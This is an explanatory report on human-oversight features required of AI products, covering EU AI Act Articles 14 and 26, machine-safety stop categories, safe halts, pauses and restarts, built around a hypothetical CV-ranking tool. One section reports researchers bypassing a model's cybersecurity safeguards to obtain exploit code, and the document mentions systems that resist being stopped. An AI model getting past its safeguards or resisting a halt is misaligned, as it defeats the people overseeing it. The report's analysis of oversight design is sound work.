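# Human oversight features in AI products: stopping, pausing, and telling users about biases and limits

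## What does a human-oversight requirement ask of an AI product?

Human oversight means that a person watches an AI system while it runs, understands its output well enough to judge it, and can overrule or stop it. Laws that mandate oversight require product features that make this possible: a control that halts the system, honest information about where it fails, and outputs that a person can interpret correctly. The main legal model is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, a regulation in force since August 2024 that sets common rules for AI systems sold or used in the EU.

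The requirement goes back to the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, which an expert group set up by the European Commission wrote in 2019. *Human oversight of AI systems*, an article in the legal newsletter In Principle, traces the requirement to the guidelines' principle of respect for human autonomy. Recital 27 in the Act's preamble repeats the guidelines' account of oversight. Article 14 turns what was advice in the guidelines into a condition for putting certain products on the market.

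### One product and the people around it

Suppose a software company sells a tool that ranks job applicants, and a retail chain uses it to sort 400 applications for a store manager's job. The tool scores each CV from 0 to 100 and shows a recruiter the top twenty. It can also be set to email rejections to everyone below a cut-off score.

Under the definitions in *Article 3* of the Act, the software company is the provider because it develops the system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name, for money or for free. The retail chain is the deployer because it uses the system under its own authority. The recruiter is the overseer if the chain has given her the job of watching the tool and stepping in when needed. The 400 applicants are affected persons because the output is about them, though most will never see it.

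"User" can mean the chain, the recruiter or the applicants. Lawyers often mean the organisation, and In Principle uses "providers and users" where the Act has "providers and deployers". Software designers usually mean the recruiter, but an applicant who uploads a CV through the chain's careers page is a user of that page. The ambiguity matters because the Act entitles each of them to different things. The provider must give the chain instructions for use, which explain what the tool is for, how well it performs and where it fails. The chain must give the recruiter training and authority, and must tell the applicants that it is using a high-risk system on them.

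According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a business can take on a provider's obligations by putting its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or changing the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. A retailer that uses a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants may therefore have to supply the required oversight features itself.

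Article 14 covers only high-risk AI systems, which face the Act's strictest product requirements. Annex III lists eight areas in which such systems occur, one of which is employment. Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission guidelines on high risk AI implications for the workplace*, a law firm's summary, includes a tool that scores or shortlists job candidates among the high-risk examples.

### What the provider must build

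*Article 14*, in the European Commission's online edition, begins by requiring the provider to build the system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. For the ranking tool, "in use" means during the hiring round, so an annual audit of old shortlists would not be enough. The overseers must be human. Software may help them, for instance by flagging odd scores, but In Principle argues that it cannot replace a person's own awareness of what the system is doing. The same commentary notes that the provider must make oversight possible but does not have to prevent the system from running unsupervised.

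Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both in intended use and in misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. In hiring, the obvious risk is discrimination, and a foreseeable misuse would be running the tool on a kind of job for which nobody tested it. Oversight is meant especially for risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. If the tool marks down women who return from parental leave, the software company therefore has to correct the tool and cannot leave recruiters to catch each case.

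Under paragraph 3, the measures must be proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use. Modest measures may be enough if the rejection emails are switched off and a recruiter still reads all 400 CVs. A tool that rejects 380 people overnight needs more, perhaps a delay before the emails go out and someone on duty who can cancel them.

Under the same paragraph, the provider builds some measures into the product where that is technically feasible and identifies others for the deployer to carry out. For example, the provider might build in a button that restores a rejected candidate, and specify that the retail chain should have a second recruiter read thirty low-ranked CVs in every round. The provider has to work out both kinds of measure before the sale, so a vendor that merely advises its customers to "keep a human in the loop" has not met this requirement.

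### The five abilities of the overseer

Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable the overseer to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

Point (a) covers understanding the system's capacities and limitations and monitoring its operation, so that the recruiter can spot anomalies and malfunctions. The ranking tool needs two features for this. The first is a plain account of which jobs and languages the provider tested the tool on and which CVs it handles badly, which overlaps with the information duties of Article 13. The second is a monitoring screen. If the tool usually fails to read 2 per cent of files and the figure jumps to 30 per cent one morning, the recruiter should see the jump before she looks at the ranking.

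Point (b) concerns automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without checking it enough, or to miss what the machine did not flag. A recruiter follows the output too readily when she invites a weak candidate because the tool ranked him second, and she misses what it did not flag when she never opens the CV ranked 140th. With a ranking tool, the unopened CV is probably the greater danger, since most applicants end up below the part of the list that anyone reads. The tool could counter this by mixing a few low-ranked files, with their scores hidden, into the recruiter's queue. The law requires only that she be able "to remain aware" of the tendency, not that she be free of it, and experiments on how well overseers catch errors show why that difference matters.

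Point (c) is about interpreting the output correctly. A score of 82 is easy to misread. It might be a percentile among these 400 applicants, an estimate of the chance that the chain will hire the person, or a measure of similarity to past hires. A recruiter who mistakes one for another will make bad decisions even if the tool is accurate, so the screen has to state what the number measures. It could also show which criteria raised or lowered a candidate's score, with links to the relevant lines of the CV.

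Under point (d), the overseer must be able to decide not to use the tool for a given vacancy, and to disregard, override or reverse a ranking. Reversal is the hardest of these to build. The overseer can move a name up a list with a click, but if the tool has already sent a rejection email, the candidate may have accepted another job. A provider can make reversal more practical by holding such emails for a day or two and keeping the rejected files open.

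Finally, under point (e), the overseer must be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state, meaning that neither the halted system nor the halt itself does harm. The ranking tool would fail this requirement if its stop button froze the scoring but let queued rejections go out. According to In Principle's summary, Recital 73 adds that, where appropriate, the system should contain constraints it cannot override, so that it reliably responds to the human operator.

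### Whom the deployer must put in charge

These features only work if a suitable person uses them, so *Article 26*, in the European Commission's edition, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. For example, a junior recruiter lacks authority if she needs her manager's signature to depart from the ranking, even with a good override button, and she lacks support if she has only an afternoon to review 400 files.

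The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, relaxed the Act's general provision on AI literacy. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The Omnibus did not change Article 26(2), so the recruiter who oversees the retail chain's ranking tool must still be competent.

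It is less clear than one would expect whether the chain must exercise oversight at all. In Principle notes that, read literally, Article 26(2) specifies who should oversee the system but not whether anyone has to. Article 26(3) also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. On that reading, an employer could buy a tool with many oversight features and use none of them.

In Principle rejects this reading. Its best argument is that deployers must follow the instructions for use, which must describe the oversight measures, so deployers must apply those measures. In Principle concedes that a careless provider may leave oversight out of the instructions. To fill that gap, it cites the preamble, which presents oversight as necessary to mitigate risk, and Article 27, which requires certain deployers to describe how they implement oversight. This is persuasive as a reading of what the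 legislators meant, though Article 26 could have stated the duty explicitly. The Omnibus has since added Article 26 to the provisions on which the Commission must issue guidelines, and those guidelines could settle the question.

### Approving, supervising and being present

Arrangements described as "human in the loop" vary widely in how much they protect an applicant. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) sort them by what happens when the human overseer does nothing.

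In this usage, a person is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without her. For example, the rejection emails wait until the recruiter clicks "send". A person is on the loop if the system produces its output by default and she can prevent or change it, as when the emails go out at six o'clock unless the recruiter stops them. The two versions of the tool could have nearly identical screens, and an established scale of automation places them at levels 5 and 6. But on a day when the recruiter is ill, the second version still rejects 380 people, while the first rejects nobody.

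The effect of supervision on the loop also depends on when it happens. A manager who reviews shortlists once a month can improve the next round but can't help applicants the tool has already rejected. Someone who sets the cut-off score before a round begins influences every decision in it, but doesn't see the individual decisions.

A recruiter who approves 380 rejections in one minute technically controls whether they go out, but Baum and Laux deny that this makes her an overseer. They define an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared for the role and in a position to monitor consciously and to intervene, so as to reduce the risks substantially. The researcher Johannes Walter, quoted by Andrews in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, likewise says that too many people treat oversight as a panacea and stop worrying once a human looks things over.

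Baum and Laux use the distinction to compare Article 14 with Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing". On that wording, the restriction depends on whether a human took part, so a perfunctory click might be enough to avoid it. Article 14 instead requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively. A well-prepared supervisor on the loop may therefore protect applicants better than an approver in the loop.

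The contrast is smaller in practice than on paper. Cornelia Kutterer, a researcher Andrews also interviewed, reads the GDPR as already requiring a "meaningful" level of human involvement. In a case about the credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision. If courts extended that reasoning to scores for job candidates, a recruiter's final click might not exempt the decision from Article 22.

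Baum and Laux go further and hold that oversight is always a role on the loop. This fits the ranking tool awkwardly, because the recruiter with her sorted list both makes the decision and oversees the tool. Article 14(4)(b) specifically mentions systems of this kind, which supply recommendations for decisions that people take. Baum and Laux accept that one person can hold both roles but regard it as a design problem, because someone who runs a process is badly placed to keep a critical distance from it. They propose adding another layer of review. In the retail chain, a compliance officer with no part in the hiring could check the quarter's rejections for patterns. In Principle finds only one case where the Act seems to require approval of each output, which is the identification of people at a distance by biometric data. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer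 acts on it, with exceptions for fields such as law enforcement and border control.

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, adding a human reviewer does not in itself take a product out of the high-risk class, because the class depends on the tool's intended purpose, which human involvement does not change. The type and degree of involvement can count only as evidence for an exemption in Article 6(3), by helping to show that the system does a narrow procedural or preparatory task, or improves work that a person has already completed. Systems that profile people cannot have the exemption. According to DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, another law firm's summary, a hiring tool may be high-risk if its output heavily influences which candidates advance, even where a recruiter formally takes the final decision.

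Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, takes the guidelines to mean that a system stays high-risk if its reviewer cannot in fact overturn its output. The guidelines' paragraphs on human involvement are stricter, since under them a recruiting tool stays high-risk even if the recruiter can overturn every ranking. That power matters at the next stage, in deciding whether the product complies with Article 14(4)(d), and a tool that does not give it to her does not comply. Bauer also notes that enforcement is difficult because an authority can see that an employer assigned and trained a reviewer, but this is poor evidence that she could overrule the system when it mattered. The guidelines are still a draft and will not bind anyone even once adopted, since only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

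### When the duties begin

Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. They were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed that date because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Under the amended Article 113, the duties apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the Annex III areas, including the ranking tool, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU product-safety law, such as medical devices.

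If the software company puts its tool on the market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules apply to that tool only once its design changes significantly. Under the Omnibus, this exemption explicitly applies to the type and model, so the company may keep selling the same version to new employers after that date without adding oversight features. A vendor that keeps reworking its ranking model may not stay exempt for long. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends no later than 2 August 2030.

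## How does a stop control bring a system to a safe halt?

Machine builders had to work out how to stop a system safely long before makers of AI products did, and much of what they learned also applies to AI. Most of it is in two international standards. ISO 13850 specifies what an emergency stop must do, and IEC 60204-1, which covers the electrical equipment of machines, classifies stops by what happens to the power.

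### What an emergency stop has to do

ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015), applies to all machines, whatever energy drives them, except hand-held and hand-operated machines and those where an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. Designers of machines in that last group have to find some other protection.

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a law article on halting machines and AI systems, quotes two of the standard's requirements. A single human action must start the emergency stop, and the stop must override all other functions. Software can easily fail both. It fails the first if a recruiter has to open a settings page, pick the vacancy and confirm twice. It fails the second if the ranking program itself has to process the click, because the button does nothing once that program freezes. The provider should therefore run the stop control separately from whatever it stops.

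Separation also has to withstand attack. Perez reports that in 2017 investigators found malware in a Saudi petrochemical plant designed to reprogram the controllers that shut the plant down safely. The malware was discovered only because it accidentally caused a shutdown.

Kollmorgen, which makes motors and drives, lists further rules for stop functions. A stop takes priority over a start. Stops that end in a loss of power must work in every operating mode, so by analogy the ranking tool's button should work even during an overnight run, when nobody has the dashboard open. Resetting the stop must not create a hazard, as it would if releasing the ranking tool's button sent out every rejection that had built up during the stop.

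### Three ways to stop

IEC 60204-1 defines three stop categories, numbered 0 to 2. According to Schneider Electric, an equipment manufacturer, the choice among them depends on a risk assessment and on what the machine has to do.

A Category 0 stop immediately cuts power to the moving parts. The standard classes this as an uncontrolled stop because nothing steers the machine while it comes to rest. The software equivalent is to kill the process or revoke the passwords and digital keys it uses to reach other services. In both cases, effects can continue after the power or access is cut. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warns operators to keep people away while a machine coasts down. Similarly, if the ranking tool has already handed sixty rejections to a mail server, killing the tool does not recall them.

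In a category 1 stop, the machine uses its own power to stop in an orderly way, and the power goes off once it is still. *Protective stop and emergency stop*, a page from the manual for ABB's IRC5 robot controller, describes a version in which the motors brake the robot and the controller cuts their power after about a second. A ranking tool built on this pattern would accept no new CVs, finish or undo the one in hand, cancel the queued emails, record its progress and then shut down. Clean-up code can hang, so the tool would also need a time limit like ABB's, with a separate timer that kills the process if the orderly stop takes too long.

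Category 2 brings the machine to a controlled stop and leaves the power on. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*, from a robot maker's manual, adds that the robot keeps to its planned path as it stops. The software equivalent is a pause, which keeps the process and its state in memory so that it can resume. wenglor's *Stop Category*, a sensor manufacturer's glossary entry, rules out Category 2 for shutdown in the event of danger and reserves it for changes of operating mode. This is probably because a fault or stray command can move a machine whose motors still have power. Similarly, a paused ranking tool still has access to the mail server, and a forgotten timer could restart it. If a provider follows the machine builders, it can offer a pause button as a useful addition but not as the only stop control.

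### What counts as a safe state

A halt is safe only if neither the act of stopping nor the stopped system causes harm. How to achieve this depends on the task the system was doing.

A chatbot that only produces text is easy to stop safely. The stop button cuts off the answer mid-sentence, which usually does no harm. But an unfinished answer about medicines may leave out a warning that would have come at the end, so the screen should mark the text as incomplete.

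The recruitment tool is harder to stop safely because it changes things outside itself. Suppose the recruiter stops it when it has scored 200 of the 400 applications. If the tool just shuts down, she may see a top-twenty list and not realise that it leaves out half the applicants. In a safe state, the tool sends no more emails, keeps all 400 applications open, labels the ranking as partial, and logs who has already received a rejection. The chain also needs a way to carry on without the tool, such as having somebody read the remaining CVs if interviews begin on Monday.

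Stopping in traffic may be dangerous for a car. At 110 km/h a car covers about 30 metres a second, and one that stops dead in a motorway lane obstructs everyone behind it. The safe state is to be stopped on the hard shoulder with the hazard lights on, and the driving system has to keep working for perhaps another minute to get there. Passenger alarms on current trains work similarly. Perez explains that the alarm applies the brakes if the train is standing at a platform, but between stations it alerts the driver, who can carry on to the next platform, where people can get off safely.

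Stopping a chemical plant abruptly can cause the accident the stop was meant to prevent, because the running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control. Cutting the power or shutting a valve at the wrong moment may cause a runaway reaction or release toxic gas. Engineers therefore fix the order of shutdown in advance and back up the operators with automatic systems that bring the plant to a defined state when a measurement crosses a threshold. In a common design, loss of power or signal also moves the plant towards that state. A software designer can do the same by letting the ranking tool send emails only while it receives a "carry on" signal from a separate monitor, so the emails also stop if the monitor fails.

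A halted system also has to stay safe while unattended. In July 2013 an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil for the night on a slope above the Quebec town of Lac-Mégantic. He had set too few hand brakes to hold it, so it also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive. When that locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down, as the railway's instructions directed. The air pressure leaked away, the train rolled into the town and derailed, and 47 people died. Perez points out that regulators responded with rules on securing stopped trains. The equivalent check for software is whether any safeguard on the halted system depends on a part that the halt, or someone cleaning up afterwards, will switch off.

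### How much happens before the halt

Even a well-designed stop takes effect only after someone has noticed the fault and decided to act. A simple formula gives the number of actions, N, that a system completes between the start of a fault and the halt:

N = r × (t_detect + t_decide + t_halt)

Here r is the number of actions per second, t_detect is the time until someone recognises the fault, t_decide is the further time until that person uses the control, and t_halt is the further time until the system stops.

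Suppose a faulty update makes the ranking tool reject everyone whose CV has two columns. The tool starts sending its 380 rejections, one every ten seconds, so r is 0.1. The recruiter finds out after half an hour, when a candidate rings. She spends two minutes deciding whether to stop the tool, which then takes ten seconds to halt. By then it has sent 193 emails. The table shows the effect of shortening one delay and leaving the others unchanged.

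| Case | t_detect | t_decide | t_halt | Emails sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 1,800 s | 120 s | 10 s | 193 |
| Button ten times faster | 1,800 s | 120 s | 1 s | 192 |
| Decision four times faster | 1,800 s | 30 s | 10 s | 184 |
| Detection ten times faster | 180 s | 120 s | 10 s | 31 |

The faster button saves one applicant from a rejection, while faster detection saves 162. The provider could speed up detection with an alert that goes off when the rejection rate jumps. Slowing the tool to one email a minute works about as well, since only 32 emails then go out during the original delays. If the tool holds every email for a day before sending it, none goes out as long as the three delays total less than a day.

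Button speed does matter when software detects the fault and decides to stop. If a system performs 100 actions a second and a monitor catches a fault and triggers the stop within a tenth of a second, a ten-second halt allows about 1,010 actions and a one-second halt about 110. The formula assumes that the system acts at a steady rate and that everything stops at the same moment. The second assumption often fails for AI agents, which act through several services at once.

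Detection time continues after an alarm if people misread it. At DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, alarms signalled high pressure during a release of methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical. The operators attributed the pressure to a familiar drainage problem, and four workers died. People may also recognise a hazard without deciding to act. The rules require pilots to break off a landing approach and go around if the aircraft is not properly lined up or not at the right speed. They do so in only about 3 per cent of such cases, according to a Flight Safety Foundation study cited by Perez.

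### A control that people will use

To keep the decision time short, a stop control should be visible, within reach and clear to an untrained person. The person on the spot also needs permission to use it. The control should be hard to trigger by accident and should confirm that the system has halted. The red button on an escalator has most of these qualities, but people can still fail to press it.

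At about 5 a.m. on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey, aged 40, fell at the bottom of a moving escalator at Davis station in Somerville, Massachusetts. His clothing caught in the mechanism and tightened around his throat. Infobae's *Revelaron imágenes del trágico accidente donde un hombre murió atrapado* (2026), drawing on NBC Boston and the Boston Globe, reports that more than a dozen people passed him in the next 22 minutes. Two briefly tried to help. Nobody pressed the stop button, and a transit employee halted the escalator at 5:21. McCluskey died ten days later. Accounts differ on when anyone called for help. Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* reports that a passer-by called 911 after about 18 minutes, while Infobae, citing records that NBC Boston reviewed, reports that nobody had contacted emergency services when the employee arrived.

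In the formula's terms, almost the whole delay was decision time, because the hazard was in plain view and the button would have worked at once. McCluskey's family blamed the indifference of the people who walked by, and that may be right for many of them. But the two who pulled at him wanted to help and still did not use the button, though it had the marking the law requires. The video does not show whether they overlooked it, did not understand it or thought they weren't allowed to touch it.

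On 31 July the same escalator caught a woman's clothing. This time the person ahead of her hit the emergency stop, and she came away with a hand injury, according to WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026). The transit authority had by then run a campaign telling riders to use the buttons. The campaign may have helped, but one rescue by someone a few steps away is weak evidence that it did. In neighbouring Cambridge, the city's *Escalator Safety* (2026) advises riders to note where the buttons are as they approach, which leaves riders to train themselves. An employer can do more for its overseers by having each recruiter press the stop once on a test batch before she needs it.

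A person may easily find the stop control but lack permission to use it. In one of Perez's scenarios, an AI agent overheats a connected oven while the only person in the kitchen is a child without an account. The ranking tool has the same problem if only an IT administrator can stop it and he leaves before the emails go out at six.

If anyone can use a stop control, someone may stop a system that is working properly. An escalator that halts abruptly can throw its riders, so for years Washington's transit authority did not publicize the stop buttons on its escalators, fearing that pranksters would press them. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. In 2018, the British train operator Greater Anglia counted 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms, which caused over 4,100 minutes of delay.

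The law usually deters needless stops with a fine, such as the one in London's railway byelaws for activating an emergency system "without reasonable cause". Engineers can also reduce the damage a needless stop does. For ordinary halts, Washington's escalators had a "glide stop" that slowed the steps over 60 inches, about a metre and a half. Software designers tend to add an "Are you sure?" box, which lengthens the decision in a real emergency and breaks the rule that a stop should take a single action. It would be better for the ranking tool to stop everything on one click and keep the queue, so that a recruiter who clicked by mistake can restart it a minute later.

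Confirmation is easy to forget because the stop seems to work without it. In 2013 a motor fault filled a carriage with smoke near Holland Park station on the London Underground. Passengers pulled the alarm, which alerted the driver as designed, but nobody told them the driver had been alerted, and the doors stayed shut. About thirteen people, including children, climbed out onto the track. Investigators found that fear had spread because the passengers "perceived little or no response". In 2023 around 100 passengers got out of a train at Clapham Common in similar circumstances.

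After a stop, the recruiter should see a message such as "Stopped at 18:32. 193 rejections sent, 187 cancelled", with the figures taken from the mail server. A greyed-out button or a message that only records her click would look just as reassuring if the emails were still going out.

### What Article 14(4)(e) leaves open

The Act contains very little of this detail. Point (e) requires that the overseer be able to intervene or to halt the system safely, but it sets no time limit for the halt, does not define the safe state, and does not mention confirmation, accidental use or restarting. Even the duty to provide a stop is not absolute, because the overseer needs these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", and the word "or" might allow a provider to offer some means of intervening instead. The argument for omitting a stop would be weak for a tool that sends rejections on its own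 overnight, since paragraph 3 ties the oversight measures to the system's risks and autonomy.

Perez's broader complaint is that he finds no rule on who may stop the system, what evidence they need, how to deal with a system that resists being stopped, or who is responsible if nobody acts in time. His first point is slightly unfair to the Act, because paragraph 4 gives the control to the people assigned to oversight and Article 26 requires the deployer to give them authority. But the Act does not settle whether anyone else may use the control, and the Davis case shows that the person nearest to the harm may be a passer-by.

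There are good reasons to leave the type of stop and the safe state unspecified. The high-risk categories range from recruitment software to systems that help manage water and electricity supplies, and a general duty to cut the power immediately would suit some of these products but make others dangerous. Machine safety standards similarly describe three categories of stop and leave the choice to a risk assessment for the particular machine.

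That argument does not justify everything the Act omits. Machine builders vary the stop from one product to the next, but they still apply certain rules to all of them, such as the single action, the priority over other functions and the safe reset. Such rules could work for AI products too. They would fit best in a harmonised standard, a European technical standard that gives products following it a presumption of legal conformity once the EU's Official Journal has cited it. The standard could also require confirmation, a declared maximum halting time and a description of the safe state in the provider's instructions for use. Legislators and courts would still have to decide who is liable when nobody presses a working stop button.

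## When should a system be paused, and when may it resume?

A pause is a middle option between overriding one output and shutting the system down permanently. An override is not enough if the same fault will spoil the next output, and a permanent shutdown may do more harm than the fault. A pause can cover the whole system or only one of its functions.

### Five measures between override and termination

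Suppose a recruiter catches the faulty update that penalises two-column CVs before any rejection emails go out. The retail chain could respond in any of these ways:

| Measure | What stays in place | Who does the work meanwhile | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold an action for approval | Scoring continues, and emails wait in a queue | The tool, with a recruiter deciding on each email | Delay and the recruiter's time |
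| Switch off one function | Everything except automatic rejection | A recruiter sends the rejections | Loss of that function and whatever depends on it |
| Restrict the tool to reading | All stored records, which the tool can read but not change | Staff enter every decision themselves | Extra data entry |
| Return to an earlier version | Applications and past decisions, with the old model and settings | The earlier version | Old faults come back |
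| Suspend the whole service | A saved copy of applications, scores and logs | Staff, or another tool | Loss of everything the tool does |

Holding actions for approval works well when they are rare and hard to reverse, but badly when there are many of them. At three minutes each, 380 held rejection emails would take a recruiter 19 hours to review, and she would probably start approving them unread. An email that nobody reviews should stay in the queue, since a hold that ends in automatic sending gives little protection.

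The chain can switch off one function only if the provider has built it to run separately from the others. If a single component both scores CVs and sends emails, stopping the emails also stops the scoring. Other software, such as a calendar that books interviews from the shortlist, may also depend on the function.

To make the tool read-only, IT staff should withdraw its permission to change records and send mail rather than rely on a setting inside the tool, which may also be faulty. The recruiter may still follow the tool's scores if they stay on the screen, so the tool should hide them or mark them as unreliable.

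Returning to an earlier version, known as a rollback, preserves most of the tool's benefit. The provider must have kept the old model with its settings and cut-off scores, and the old version must be able to read records the new one created. A rollback does not undo past decisions, so someone still has to review any rejections the faulty version sent.

According to Perez's summary, ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation, recommends preparing for rollbacks and for turning features off as part of a documented plan for handling failures. Perez classes this passage as non-binding guidance.

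Suspending the whole service is the most disruptive option but the easiest to get right, because nobody has to know where the fault lies. A sensible rule is to choose the narrowest measure that is certain to contain the fault. If the recruiter knows only that rejections have tripled, the chain should suspend the tool. Once engineers have traced the fault to page layout, the chain could resume using the tool for single-column CVs and have staff read the rest.

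### When a deployer must suspend use

Once Article 26 of the AI Act applies, deployers will sometimes have to suspend use of a high-risk system. Paragraph 5, in the European Commission's edition, requires them to monitor the system based on its instructions for use. If they have "reason to consider" that using it as instructed may result in a risk, they must suspend its use and, without undue delay, inform the provider or distributor and the national authority that supervises products on the market.

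A reason to think that a risk may exist is enough to start the chain, even without proof. But not every fault counts as a risk. *Article 79* of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act takes its definition from the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance and limits it to risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Under the 2019 regulation, the potential harm must also go beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's purpose.

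A ranking tool that marks down women returning from parental leave would probably meet this test, but one that is just slow would not. The two-column fault is harder to classify. Rejecting people for their page layout is arbitrary, and it may be indirect discrimination if applicants from certain countries tend to use that layout. The safer course is to suspend the tool while the chain checks whether they do.

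It is also unclear whether a partial pause is enough. The duty is to suspend the use of "that system", so a chain that switches off the rejection emails but lets recruiters keep relying on the faulty scores may not have complied. But if the emails created the whole risk, the chain could argue that it has ended the only dangerous use. The Commission's forthcoming guidelines could settle this too.

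Paragraph 5 covers use that follows the instructions. If the chain caused the problem by using the tool for jobs that the instructions exclude, Article 26(1) already requires it to end that use. Deployers have a separate duty to report a serious incident immediately, first to the provider and then to the importer or distributor and the authorities. The Act does not mention suspension there, but a serious incident will nearly always give a deployer reason to suspect a risk.

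As Perez notes, the Act does not specify conditions for resuming operation. Article 26(5) requires neither proof of repair nor the authority's consent before the deployer resumes use, so a careful deployer has to write its own conditions.

### The return of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic withdrew two general-purpose models and brought them back in stages. It had released both on 9 June, Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity. They share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block potentially harmful cybersecurity requests.

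On 12 June, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and an Axios report cited by Perez said the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer because, as *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains, it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. It left its other models running. A business that relied on Fable 5 therefore needed another model that same evening.

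The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic disagreed that this justified withdrawing the model. Every other model that Anthropic tested, including less capable ones, could produce the same demonstration.

Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. When it blocks a request, Fable 5's users see a notice, and an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Researchers at the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

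Access came back in stages. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on Anthropic's own products the next day. Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms were to follow as soon as possible. Until 7 July, subscription plans included Fable 5 for up to half of a customer's weekly usage limit. Anthropic did not present this cap as a safety measure, but limiting use also limits the harm if a repair fails.

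Mythos 5 came back first even though it has fewer safeguards. Its users were few and already vetted, so the government could reopen access for named organisations. A provider planning a staged return should consider both who will use the system and what it can do.

The published evidence for the system's return is fairly narrow, and most of it comes from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in reopening. The 99 per cent figure covers one technique, and Anthropic did not state how many attempts it is based on. The company also doubts that any model can fully resist such bypasses. The new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding, but Anthropic did not say how much more often. A classifier can block almost every attack by also blocking a lot of legitimate work, so a test before a restart should measure both the attacks it misses and the legitimate work it blocks.

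Anthropic also complained that companies and governments have no agreed standard for when a bypass is serious enough to act on. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it is drafting a score based on how much a bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many harmful tasks it works for, how little effort it takes to use in an attack, and how easily others could find it. An employer could agree on similar criteria in advance. For the ranking tool, these might be how many applicants the fault affects, how badly it hurts them, and whether the chain can still reverse the decisions.

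### Designing a return to service

Before the chain restarts the ranking tool, it needs to know what caused the fault. It also needs to test the repaired tool on CVs that triggered the fault and on CVs that the tool used to handle correctly, because a repair can break something else. If the repaired tool handles *n* randomly chosen two-column CVs without an error, then with 95 per cent confidence its true error rate on such CVs is below roughly 3/*n*. This limit is nearly 10 per cent after 30 clean tests and about 1 per cent after 300.

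Restarting a system should require more authority than stopping it, because a mistaken restart repeats the harm, while a mistaken stop does little harm if the tool has saved its state. Neither the engineer who made the repair nor the manager waiting to fill vacancies should approve the restart. In the retail chain, the compliance officer could sign off after comparing the test results with the tool's logs, which Article 26(6) requires deployers to keep for at least six months.

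The chain could first run the tool with its scores hidden from recruiters and compare those scores with the recruiters' own decisions. It could then use the tool in one region, holding every rejection for approval, and turn automatic emails back on last. Managers should set the conditions for moving forward or back before each stage begins, because the pressure to resume full use grows with the backlog.

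The size of that backlog, B, is easy to estimate:

B = (a − m) × D

Here a is the number of applications that arrive each day, m is the number staff can handle by hand each day, and D is the length of the pause in days. After the restart, staff can check c applications a day with the tool running, so the backlog B takes B / (c − a) days to clear.

Suppose 200 applications arrive each day across the chain and staff can handle 120 by hand. A ten-day pause leaves 800 waiting. If staff can check 300 a day after the restart, 100 more than arrive, they clear the backlog in eight days. The tool could score all 800 in minutes, but releasing the results at once would give staff nearly three days of checking on the first morning, when the repaired tool most needs watching.

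Some of the queue will also be out of date, because applicants will have withdrawn, vacancies will have closed, and recruiters will have decided some cases by hand. The tool should not change those decisions, and it should discard any scores and unsent emails from the faulty version.

### Pauses in the hands of users

Some users can also stop an AI service for themselves. China's interim measures on human-like AI services, in force since 15 July 2026, cover services, such as AI companions, that imitate a person's character and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. They do not cover services without this interaction, including customer service and work assistants, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026).

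Article 19 requires providers to offer a convenient way to exit. According to the law firm City-Yuwa's Japanese translation of the measures, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), users may ask to leave through an on-screen control, by voice or by typing a keyword. The provider must then stop the service promptly and must not obstruct the exit by prolonging the interaction. An AI companion that responds to such a request with "Are you leaving already?" would probably break this rule.

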